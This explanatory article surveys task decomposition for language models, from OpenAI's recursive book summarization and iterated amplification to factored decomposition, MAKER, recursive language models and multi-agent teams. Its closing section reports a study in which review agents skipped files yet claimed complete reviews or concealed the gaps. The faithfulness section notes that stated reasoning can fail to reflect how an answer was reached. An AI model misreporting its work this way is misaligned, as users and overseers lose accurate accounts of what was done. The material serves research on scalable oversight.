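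3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries, and the model summarizes the joined text in at most 192 tokens.
4. The program joins up to eight of the resulting summaries, and the model summarizes those. This repeats until one summary remains.

An average book has about 200 sections and 20 summaries at the next level, and most books need three rounds of merging. The same model summarizes at every level, because each task is to condense a text to a fifth to a tenth of its length.

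A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to follow by itself, so the model also receives as many summaries of what came before it as fit in the context window. Including the earlier text itself worked less well because the window was too small for the model to use it. The model gets no information about what comes later.

*Romeo and Juliet* is short enough to need only two rounds of merging. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a newsletter article, gives the word counts at each stage:

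| Stage | Number of texts | Total words | Average words per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The play, cut into sections | 72 | 25,433 | 353 |
| Summaries of the sections | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 |

The model did 80 separate summarizing tasks for this play, and the final summary has one word for every 219 in the original.

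Some of those tasks went wrong. Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* reprints a lower-level summary of the balcony scene, in which Juliet asks Romeo whether he is Romeo and a Montague, and he says he is neither. In the play he is both, and is offering to give up his name if she dislikes it.

A worse mistake reached the final summary, which says that Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In fact, he believes she is already dead and wants to kill himself. The error probably comes from the lines in which Romeo tells the poison to "go with me to Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee," which a reader could easily take for a murder plan without the rest of the play. The models that merged the summaries had no access to those lines, and the mistake takes up nine of the final 116 words. GPT-3's original training data probably included the whole play, but that didn't prevent the error.

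A person can at least trace such a mistake. OpenAI published an explorer that lets readers follow a statement in the final summary down through the tree to the original passage. When a model summarizes a whole book in one step, the only way to investigate a mistake is to search the book.

### How people trained the model

Labelers first wrote summaries, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries and chose the better one in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to write summaries that the reward model would score highly. A penalty kept GPT-3 from drifting too far from the model it was before reinforcement learning.

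The labelers judged coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also considered abstraction, meaning whether a summary described larger developments instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its length, so that a longer one wouldn't be rated higher just for containing more.

Comparisons took much less time than demonstrations. A labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a section of the original text and 4 minutes to summarize it. After reading the section, a labeler could compare three summaries with one another, at about 1.8 minutes per comparison. Once the model had been trained on enough demonstrations, comparisons also improved it more than further demonstrations did. A smaller version of GPT-3 learned more from 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons than from 20,000 demonstrations.

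Without decomposition, a labeler would have had to read a whole book and then spend over an hour writing the summary. Wu and colleagues estimate that each such example would have taken more than 50 times as much human time as one task in the tree. In the time they spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

This estimate covers the effort needed to collect one example, not to train a good model. A judgment of a whole-book summary gives direct information about what the researchers wanted, while a judgment of one section gives a little information about part of it. Wu and colleagues didn't train a model on whole books for comparison, which they thought was probably infeasible with GPT-3's small context window. Collecting several summaries from each reader of a book would also have reduced the reading time per summary, but the researchers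 found it hard to get labelers to write summaries that were really different.

### What the labelers could not see

Labelers compared each merged summary only with the summaries that the model had received, without reading the corresponding part of the book. This saved most of the reading, but labelers couldn't catch errors already in those summaries.

Suppose a section summary names the butler as the person who locked the door, when in the book the gardener did. The summary at the next level is judged against this section summary, so it looks accurate if it repeats the mistake and wrong if it names the gardener. Training at that level therefore rewards the model for preserving the error.

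Omissions are a similar problem. If a section summary leaves out an important event, nobody who judges the higher levels can know it is missing. The model also earned nothing at the lower level for keeping a detail that turned out to matter, because no reward passed from one task to another. Labelers were instructed to penalize small details, which is sensible for a summary of two pages but discourages the model from keeping a clue whose importance appears 200 pages later.

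Training thus measured only the quality of individual summarization steps, on the assumption that doing each step well would produce a good summary of the whole book.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe a better arrangement, in which labelers at every level would judge a summary against the original passage of the book. They would use the lower-level summaries as help and open the original text whenever those summaries seemed confusing or contradictory. This is closer to Christiano's description of the amplification step. The researchers chose the simpler version because GPT-3's context window was small and the better arrangement would have required more software and harder work from labelers.

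### Results on forty new books

For the final test, OpenAI used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed on how the models' summaries ranked nearly 80 percent of the time.

More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, which is about the average for a human summary, and more than 15 percent scored 5. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5 percent is about six summaries. The model's average score was still well below the human average. It was also below the average rating for any individual task in the tree, as one would expect if errors build up from level to level.

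Reinforcement learning clearly helped the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. For *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash, one summary by the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 6. A summary by the version that had only imitated demonstrations repeated the same sentence about the boy's fame nine times and scored 1.

Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters. It also gave too much space to the early parts of books, had trouble with flashbacks, and often missed the main point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The model did best on nonfiction. Only six books on the list were nonfiction, and five of them were among the seven highest-rated.

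Older books were less useful for testing because the model could rely on its memory of them. When the researchers changed many names in a *Harry Potter* book, including Voldemort's, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, GPT-3 matched or nearly matched the best published results without being given any text or summary. The researchers therefore gave the summaries to a different model, which performed competitively with those results but worse than the best earlier system. OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning of that system.

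A small trial with the same questions is more informative about decomposition. Normally the model summarized each section without being given the questions that would be asked later. In the trial, the researchers put the question into every task in the tree and instructed the model to answer it or to summarize whatever was relevant. By their own count, the final output correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the tasks didn't include the question. Including the question evidently helped the model select what to keep. But the whole tree had to run again for each question, and a general summary has no single question to put into the tasks.

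### Why training on the whole tree did not help

Training began with sections from the opening of each book. It then moved to the "first subtree", which is the first 10 to 13 sections plus the task of merging their summaries, and finally to tasks from the entire tree.

The first subtree covers only about 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, or roughly the first 5 percent of a typical book. The model trained only on this part did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. Its summaries also contained slightly more of the words in the reference summaries of BookSum, another collection of books, and led to slightly better answers on NarrativeQA.

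This was a practical success, since feedback on opening pages was enough to train a system that could summarize a 300-page novel. It was less encouraging as a test of iterated amplification. The skill learned on easy tasks carried over to harder ones, but training on the harder ones produced no improvement that the researchers could measure.

The last full-tree model was even worse than the one before it, at every level of the tree. (OpenAI had noticed this earlier, and had already decided to use the better model for its other results.)

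Training is difficult partly because a model's inputs change as it learns. To learn to merge section summaries, the model trains on summaries that an existing model wrote. Training also changes how it writes section summaries, so when it next runs the whole tree, the merging step receives text unlike the text it was trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It is more severe late in a book and high in the tree, where each input depends on a long series of earlier outputs.

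One of their models, for example, often began its summaries by saying that some character "reflects". Ten summaries in a row with that opening would be unusual input for a merging step that hadn't been trained on them. The researchers addressed this by starting each round of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained on demonstrations. They didn't measure how much the changing inputs hurt performance, but they generally found that more training on original sections led to better ratings one level up.

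This problem was milder in the 2018 puzzles, because new training answers came automatically as the model improved. People had to label the book examples, so the labels always referred to an earlier model's output. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote new summaries one level below the task it was practising, while the summaries further down came from a tree prepared in advance.

Wu and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the disappointing results:

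- They did little tuning of the training settings for the largest model, because each run was expensive.
- Input summaries became less coherent higher in the tree, and labelers agreed with each other less when they judged the inputs to be incoherent. Training on high-level tasks too early therefore meant learning from unreliable judgments.
- Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were summaries of original text. In a real tree, such tasks make up nearly nine tenths of the total. The best full-tree model did better at the higher levels than the first-subtree model, but worse at the lower ones.

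None of this explains why the last model got worse at everything after training on more data. The researchers had no good hypothesis and couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. The failure therefore doesn't show that training at higher levels can't work, but it did occur in the part of the project that most resembled repeated amplification.

### How much of iterated amplification was there

Wu and colleagues describe their method as an instance of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. (It also counts as recursive reward modelling, if one thinks of the lower summaries as help for the person who evaluates the higher ones.) The central idea was present: people judged tasks that were too long for them to do unaided, using the model's own work on smaller tasks. Other parts differed from the 2018 experiments or were missing:

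| Part of the method | Puzzles in 2018 | Books in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting the task | A program for each puzzle, which a predictor learned to imitate | A fixed rule for cutting text, with nothing learned |
| Combining the subanswers | The program, then the predictor | The model, trained on human demonstrations and comparisons |
| What the model sees when it answers a subquestion | All the data of the puzzle | One section or group of summaries, plus summaries of earlier text |
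| Distillation | The model learned to give the final answer directly | None; the whole tree runs for every book |

Unlike the puzzle experiments, the book study tested a training signal from real people and a model that worked on each piece of text without access to the rest. But because the rule for dividing the text was fixed, the study provides no evidence that a model can learn to choose good subquestions.

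Distilling the tree would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, which GPT-3 couldn't. Wu and colleagues add that distillation wouldn't have reduced computation much, since most of the work is reading the original sections, which any model has to do. The reduction in computation that justified distillation in 2018 was mostly absent because a summary tree grows in proportion to the length of the book, not exponentially.

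### What gets lost between sections

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. It is clear from the chapter that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, working from one section, wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage".

The model had misinterpreted an ambiguous phrase, and a few earlier or later paragraphs would probably have corrected the error. Larger sections would help, as would a system in which the model could query what was happening at the time, which a fixed rule for cutting text doesn't allow. The instructions did let summaries mark doubtful statements with "[maybe]", but a model can do that only if it detects the ambiguity.

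Mystery novels are harder to summarize because a detail in chapter 2 may seem trivial until the detective explains it in chapter 30, and by then the summary of chapter 2 has left it out. Summaries of earlier text can't help, because the explanation comes later. A system could reread chapter 2 after reaching the end, but it would need a way to determine what to look for.

Wu and colleagues also describe themes spread thinly across a book, such as slowly growing love or resentment. Each sign of such a theme may be too minor for a chapter summary, although together the signs are a large part of what the book is about. Rereading one chapter wouldn't be enough, since no single chapter contains the theme. The judges in Ought's movie-review study had the same trouble with evidence scattered across a review.

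Sometimes the missing information is a premise that every section needs. Finn, the narrator of *In an Instant*, dies in a car crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. One of the model's summaries says that the crash kills her friend Mo, but then describes Mo at a wedding, where she notices that her mother is alone and sends someone to dance with her. The model apparently misidentified the narrator. The labelers gave this summary a 2.

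Wu and colleagues think that a learned decomposition might solve some of these problems but perhaps not all, and they leave open which kinds of tasks can be decomposed. They also wish they had made the lowest-level tasks smaller, because the reward model worked better on short online posts in an earlier project. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but mistakes like "her hand in marriage" become more likely.

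### Hierarchical summaries after context windows grew

The tree was partly a way around GPT-3's small context window. Later models could read far more text at once, so researchers could ask for a summary of a whole novel in a single request. They also kept using the tree, but usually without the training on human feedback. In this version, called hierarchical merging, they prompt an ordinary language model to summarize each piece and then merge the summaries.

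*BooookScore* (2023), an early study of hierarchical merging, compared it with a method in which the model reads the book in order and keeps revising a single summary. Omissions were the most common error under both methods, and hierarchical merging made fewer errors of every type except inconsistencies. That exception makes sense because the separate summaries may describe the same character or event in conflicting ways. *BookAsSumQA* (November 2025) still used both methods, with pieces of about 2,048 tokens.

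Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared hierarchical merging with summarizing in one pass. They used 194 books published after 2022 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which can read 128,000 tokens. They also tested a version of merging in which the model received key sentences from the book along with the lower summaries. The larger Llama model got these results:

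| Method | Agreement with the facts in an expert's summary | Consistency with the book | Correct claims in the summary of one book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60% |
| Hierarchical merging | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59% |
| Merging with key sentences from the book | 45.6 | 58.5 | 73% |

(The first two columns are automatic scores out of 100.)

Merging captured more of what the experts considered important but was no more faithful to the book. The one-pass method was at a disadvantage because the books averaged 133,000 tokens, and many didn't fit into the context window. The researchers cut off the text that didn't fit, so summaries of those books would miss important facts from the end. The last column covers a single book, and the differences in it amount to a few claims.

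The gain from adding key sentences supports an arrangement that Wu and colleagues described but did not build, in which whoever merges the summaries can consult the source. However, the original sentences were a poor substitute for the lower summaries, which evidently helped select what mattered. When Ou and Lapata merged only extracted passages, the larger model's agreement with the experts' facts fell to 25 or less, because the passages focused on casual dialogue and scenery.

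Other results favored hierarchy or larger pieces. *NexusSum* (2025) reported that a hierarchical system of several language-model agents summarized screenplays better than long-context models did. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) compared pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, all larger than OpenAI's sections. A language model acting as judge scored the larger pieces higher for coherence and for how well they supported reasoning across sections.

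By 2026 the best models could read a long novel with room to spare. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarize 150 novels, the longest of which had 488,000 tokens. They matched every sentence of each summary to the chapters it described, and did the same with summaries from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22 percent of chapters. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 skipped 17 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 percent, while the smallest models skipped more than 40 percent. These averages include requests that gave the model only the title and author, so they probably understate what the models could do with the text in front of them. (GPT 5.4 also wrote longer summaries than the Wikipedia editors, which makes it easier to mention every chapter.)

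Most of the models concentrated on endings much more than the human writers did, especially when they had the full text. OpenAI's labelers had complained of the opposite in 2021. Hicke and colleagues also examined which chapters one small model, Qwen 3.5 (9b), attended to as it wrote each sentence. In about 90 percent of cases for a 17-chapter novel, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the sentence described. For a 51-chapter novel, this fell to about 30 percent.

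Neither Ou and Lapata nor Hicke and colleagues compared the two methods on a leading 2026 model. Hicke and colleagues also measured which chapters a summary covers, which doesn't show whether it describes them accurately. But if a model can read a whole novel and cover about as many chapters as human editors do, there is much less reason to build a tree of summaries with a person judging each level.

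Models' memory of famous books still complicates such comparisons. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 famous books with and without the text. A language-model judge usually preferred the summaries written from the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, it often preferred those written from memory.

Hierarchy has remained useful for finding relevant passages in long texts. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), a system that used a text's structure to choose passages answered 81 percent of questions about articles correctly, versus 70 percent for a simple search. It did about as well as a model that read the entire article, while reading a quarter as much. On novels, it only tied with the simple search. It was slightly better at questions that required information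 from several places and slightly worse at questions about single facts.

Some developers still train models to write intermediate summaries, but reward them differently. *ReSum* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models summarize their own reasoning at intervals. The reward came from the outcome of the whole attempt, and the training method then assigned credit to each summary. Accuracy rose by 4 percent, and the attempts became 18.6 percent shorter. In OpenAI's book project, the reward for each summary had come from a person's judgment, regardless of the quality of the final result. Rewarding the outcome solves the problem of losing details that matter only later, since dropping them leads to a worse result. But it requires a reliable way to score the result, which iterated amplification was supposed to make unnecessary.

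For book summaries, that score is still expensive. Ou and Lapata cite an estimate that checking the claims in summaries of one book costs $200 to $250 and takes 10 hours, on top of reading the book, so they checked only one book. Researchers have therefore begun to split up the checking. Hicke and colleagues gave their matching model one chapter at a time, to avoid the weaknesses with long texts that they were trying to measure. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect false statements in summaries of novels, found that comparing small blocks of a summary with the matching parts of the book used far fewer tokens than comparing it with the whole text. Its program keeps a sentence that starts with a pronoun together with the one before it, so that it is clear who "she" is. This works for claims that a single passage can settle, but a claim that two characters slowly come to resent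 each other has no matching passage to check.

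## Experiments in which language models break up questions

OpenAI's book project left open whether a model can choose good subquestions itself. Other researchers have tested decomposition on arithmetic, scientific papers, general knowledge and software. Some let the model break up the question itself, while others supplied the decomposition and tested only whether the model could carry it out.

These studies measure accuracy, faithfulness and resource use, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is how often the final answer is right. Faithfulness is whether the stated steps produced the answer, since a model can write an argument for an answer it would have given anyway. Resource use covers model calls, time and money. Anyone who wants to supervise a model by checking its steps needs faithfulness as much as accuracy, because checking steps that didn't influence the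 answer is of little use.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open research collective, gave GPT-3 arithmetic that it could rarely do without intermediate steps, such as evaluating the nested expression (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In the step-by-step version, the prompt contained ten worked examples that simplified an expression from the inside out, and GPT-3 solved new ones the same way. In the direct version, the examples showed only problems and answers.

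A harder task used functions that branch. Each function called the one below it twice, so working out the third one took seven evaluations in all. One call to GPT-3 listed the values it needed, further calls worked those out, and a last call combined them. Splitting up the work helped in both tasks:

| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, directly | Branching, split up | Branching, directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
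| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Part of the gain could have come from the longer text, which lets a model do more computation. EleutherAI checked this on the nested expressions by padding the direct version with blank spaces to the same length, and accuracy fell slightly.

Accuracy dropped quickly with depth, because one wrong step spoils the result. At depth 3, 46 percent of the step-by-step answers to nested expressions had broken notation or the wrong number of steps. (The branching prompt may have made matters worse. One printed example gives f(5) as 5 and then calculates with 44, the correct value, so a model that copied the example would ignore the subanswer it had just received.)

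In both tasks, people supplied the decomposition through the worked examples, and one procedure solved every problem of a given type. On MathQA, a collection of word problems with five answer choices, GPT-3 scored at most 22 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Worked solutions didn't help. The problems needed different procedures, and the solutions often left out the hard part, such as realizing that distance is speed times time.

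### Ought's developers debug the steps

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how Ought's developers wrote and improved programs for its research assistant, Elicit. Each program split a task among several model calls. One task was to describe the placebo, or dummy treatment, in a clinical trial:

1. The developer starts with a simple program. One model call finds the most relevant section of the paper, and another extracts the placebo from it.
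2. The program runs on papers for which the developer already has the right answers.
3. When an answer is wrong, the developer opens a record of every call and its output, using a tool called ICE. Perhaps the program found the wrong section, or perhaps it found the right one and misread it.
4. The developer fixes the step that failed. For example, the program might first list the experiments in the paper and then ask about each one separately.
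5. The developer repeats this until the program works well or the time and money run out.

On papers that the developers had set aside for testing, accuracy improved on all three of Ought's tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

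These are large gains on work that Elicit's users wanted done. But human developers designed the decompositions and left only occasional choices to the model. They also always had correct answers to compare against, whereas iterated amplification is meant to work without them. Reppert and colleagues also say their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts, which later models have less trouble doing.

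Models also had trouble combining the answers to subquestions. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 measurement by Ofir Press and colleagues, in which a model that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40 percent of the time.

Reppert and colleagues at Ought expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" their step-by-step approach, process supervision, on performance.

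### Faithful reasoning and its price in accuracy

At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether decomposition makes a model's stated reasoning more honest. They used a model from the Claude 1.3 family and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and compared three ways of prompting it:

- *Chain of thought.* The model writes out its reasoning and then answers.
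- *Chain-of-thought decomposition.* The model writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text, so it can see everything throughout.
- *Factored decomposition.* The model writes subquestions, and each goes to a fresh copy that sees nothing else. The model can then ask more subquestions, and a final call combines the subanswers.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model split this into questions about when each band formed, received the answers 1996 and 2004, and concluded that The Shins came first. The model split up the questions itself, imitating 14 examples that the researchers had assembled and corrected.

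Two tests of faithfulness gave the clearest differences. In one, the researchers inserted a mistake into a step, let the model write the rest of the reasoning, and checked whether the final answer changed. In the other, the user remarked that a wrong answer was probably correct. If accuracy fell and the reasoning never mentioned the remark, the reasoning did not fully explain the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
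| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful on both tests, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of chain of thought. It was still more accurate than a prompt with examples but no reasoning, which scored 79.7 percent.

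The separate contexts explain much of the result. A copy asked when Paramore formed isn't shown the user's remark, so the remark can't influence it. The model that writes the subquestions and combines the answers is still shown the remark, which is probably why some of the effect remained. Subquestions alone were not enough. When the model wrote them all in one text, the remark had an even larger effect than with chain of thought.

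Isolation also caused errors. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that was unanswerable without more context, and sometimes repeated it when no answer came back. Wei Dai's objection that workers see too little therefore applies here too, although hiding the rest of the task also hid misleading information.

In the corrupted-step test, an answer counts as more faithful if a wrong step changes it. But the same dependence means that a system's own mistakes can make its answers wrong, so a developer who wants both faithfulness and accuracy needs steps that are nearly always right.

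### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to get every step right, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In an earlier study, leading reasoning models could handle five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

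MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next call.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. If the first four answers are A, A, B and A, the score is 3 to 1 and it needs another vote. If the fifth is also A, A wins by 4 to 1. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, all s steps come out right with probability

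[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Lead required | Each answer right 99% of the time | Each answer right 99.9% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | nearly 100% |

The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps. If each call instead produced several moves, two calls would have to agree on the whole sequence, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with its length.

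Voting can't remove errors that the copies share. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had noticed that a model tends to write long answers when its reasoning goes wrong. This removed some cases in which two answers to the same step were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Otherwise, errors were nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times.

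The final run made no mistakes. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The researchers estimated that this saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered, because an inexpensive model can answer tiny questions reliably.

People supplied the decomposition by defining a step as one move and including a known strategy in each prompt. The puzzle also suits the method because a short description of the disks contains everything required for the next call, all the steps are of the same type, and a program can tell whether two votes agree. The researchers knew the right move in every position, so they could measure the error rate in advance. An ordinary program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle.

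Meyerson and colleagues present the result as a test of carrying out a solution, not of finding one. Within those limits, it resolves the old worry that errors would pile up over many steps. They leave open whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or have one that nobody could feasibly find. In a preliminary experiment with results they call promising, copies of a model proposed ways to split up multiplications of large numbers and voted on the proposals.

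### Recursive language models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose the decomposition. Their system stores the user's text as a variable in a Python programming environment. At first, the model sees only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, divide it up and call a language model on the pieces. The code can make these calls in a loop, so a few lines are enough to ask a question about every line of a long document.

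The permitted depth limits how many times the work can be divided. If it is 1, the pieces go to ordinary language models. If it is greater, they go to models that have their own programming environment and can divide the work again. A related design in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also gives each subproblem its own context and passes only the answer back.

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the subcalls. In a benchmark called OOLONG, the model has to classify almost every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the totals. OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries, so the amount of work grows with the square of the list's length. The table gives the score out of 100 and the average cost per question:

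| Method | OOLONG | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Code but no subcalls | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Both lists were short enough for GPT-5 to read in full, so the gain came from working through them piece by piece. The cost of recursive runs varied widely. Across the benchmarks, the typical run was cheaper than a direct call to GPT-5, but a few runs went on so long that the average cost was higher.

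Greater depth didn't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score rose from 36 to 48 at depth 1, then fell to 26 at depth 2. The model often made coding mistakes, and letting the subcalls write code too gave it more chances to fail.

Another of their experiments compares decompositions that the model found with ones that people helped to design. LongCoT-mini is a set of long problems made of parts that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 attempted them directly, then as a recursive model, and then as a recursive model with written hints on how to split up the problems:

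| Subject | Direct answer | Model's own decomposition | With human hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In chess and logic, GPT-5.2 needed little help. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse when it decomposed questions itself than when it didn't decompose them, but with the hints it did better than without decomposition. The drop in performance from its own decompositions is a problem for the 2018 argument that help can't make a task harder. GPT-5.2 could have chosen not to split a question, but it evidently didn't recognize when not to.

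Zhang and colleagues found that showing the model an example of a good decomposition improved its results on OOLONG, even when the example came from an unrelated task. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 recorded runs in which a much larger model had split up the questions. Its scores on four other tasks rose by a median of 28 percent. Like the predictor in the 2018 puzzles, Qwen3-8B learned to split up questions by imitation, but its examples came from another model.

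*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction, had less favorable results. It tested DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on 20 questions per condition, running each question once. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when answering directly, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1 at depth 1, but the 0 is misleading. In an early run that also scored 0, DeepSeek had found the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of the required format.

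Wang also tried a simple task, finding one item hidden in a long text. When DeepSeek read the text directly, it found the item every time, taking 3.6 seconds on average. At depth 1 it was right 85 percent of the time and took 89 seconds, and at depth 2 accuracy fell to 70 percent and the time rose to nearly six minutes. When asked at depth 2 for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, DeepSeek lost track of the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable.

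### One agent against several

Researchers can also divide a task among a team of agents, which are language models that work in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what they find. Many comparisons favor teams simply because several agents do more computation than one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

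The experiments tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. People designed the four types of team: agents that worked separately, agents that exchanged messages, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. Within these teams, the models handled each task themselves.

On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, in relative terms. This work is easy to divide, since one agent can examine a company's revenue while another examines its costs. On web browsing, agents that exchanged messages scored 9.2 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in a game, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Each step of a plan changes what is possible next, so an agent that handles one part needs to know about all the others. Sharing this information also uses computation that a single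 agent can spend on the plan.

Kim and colleagues found that agents working separately multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. Teams also tended to lose their advantage over a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 percent of a task correctly. As models improve, more tasks will pass that point, although harder tasks will replace them.

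The statistical model behind these patterns explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, but it correctly identified the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out cases. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that the effect of adding copies of one model depends on the task. On college computer science questions, accuracy fell and results varied more between runs as the group grew.

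### Delegating agents and their reports

A team of agents can do more of the work than a single agent and still give its user a false account of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). They planted defects in large collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and asked agents to review the files. Three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6 did each review under two conditions, one requiring the agent to hand substantial parts of the work to subagents and the other requiring it to do everything itself. The agents decided how to divide the files.

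| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files opened at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the work. All the files would have fitted into each model's context window, so a single agent could have read everything, but often didn't. Unlike Kim and colleagues' work, however, this comparison didn't hold the amount of computation equal, so some of the gain may have come from extra work that the instruction to delegate encouraged.

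A report counted as misleading if the agent had missed a file and either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The higher percentage in the last row is hard to interpret because delegation left fewer incomplete reviews, and those that remained may have been the harder cases. The number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183. Explicit false claims fell from 207 to 98, while reports that did not mention the gap rose from about 69 to 85.

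A user who receives a report from a delegating agent is therefore more likely to get a complete review, but if the review is incomplete, the agent will almost never disclose it. GPT-5.6 models almost never disclosed gaps even without subagents. Claude models disclosed them less often when they delegated. Claude Fable 5 disclosed the gap in about a third of its incomplete solo reviews, but in none of its 22 incomplete reviews with subagents.

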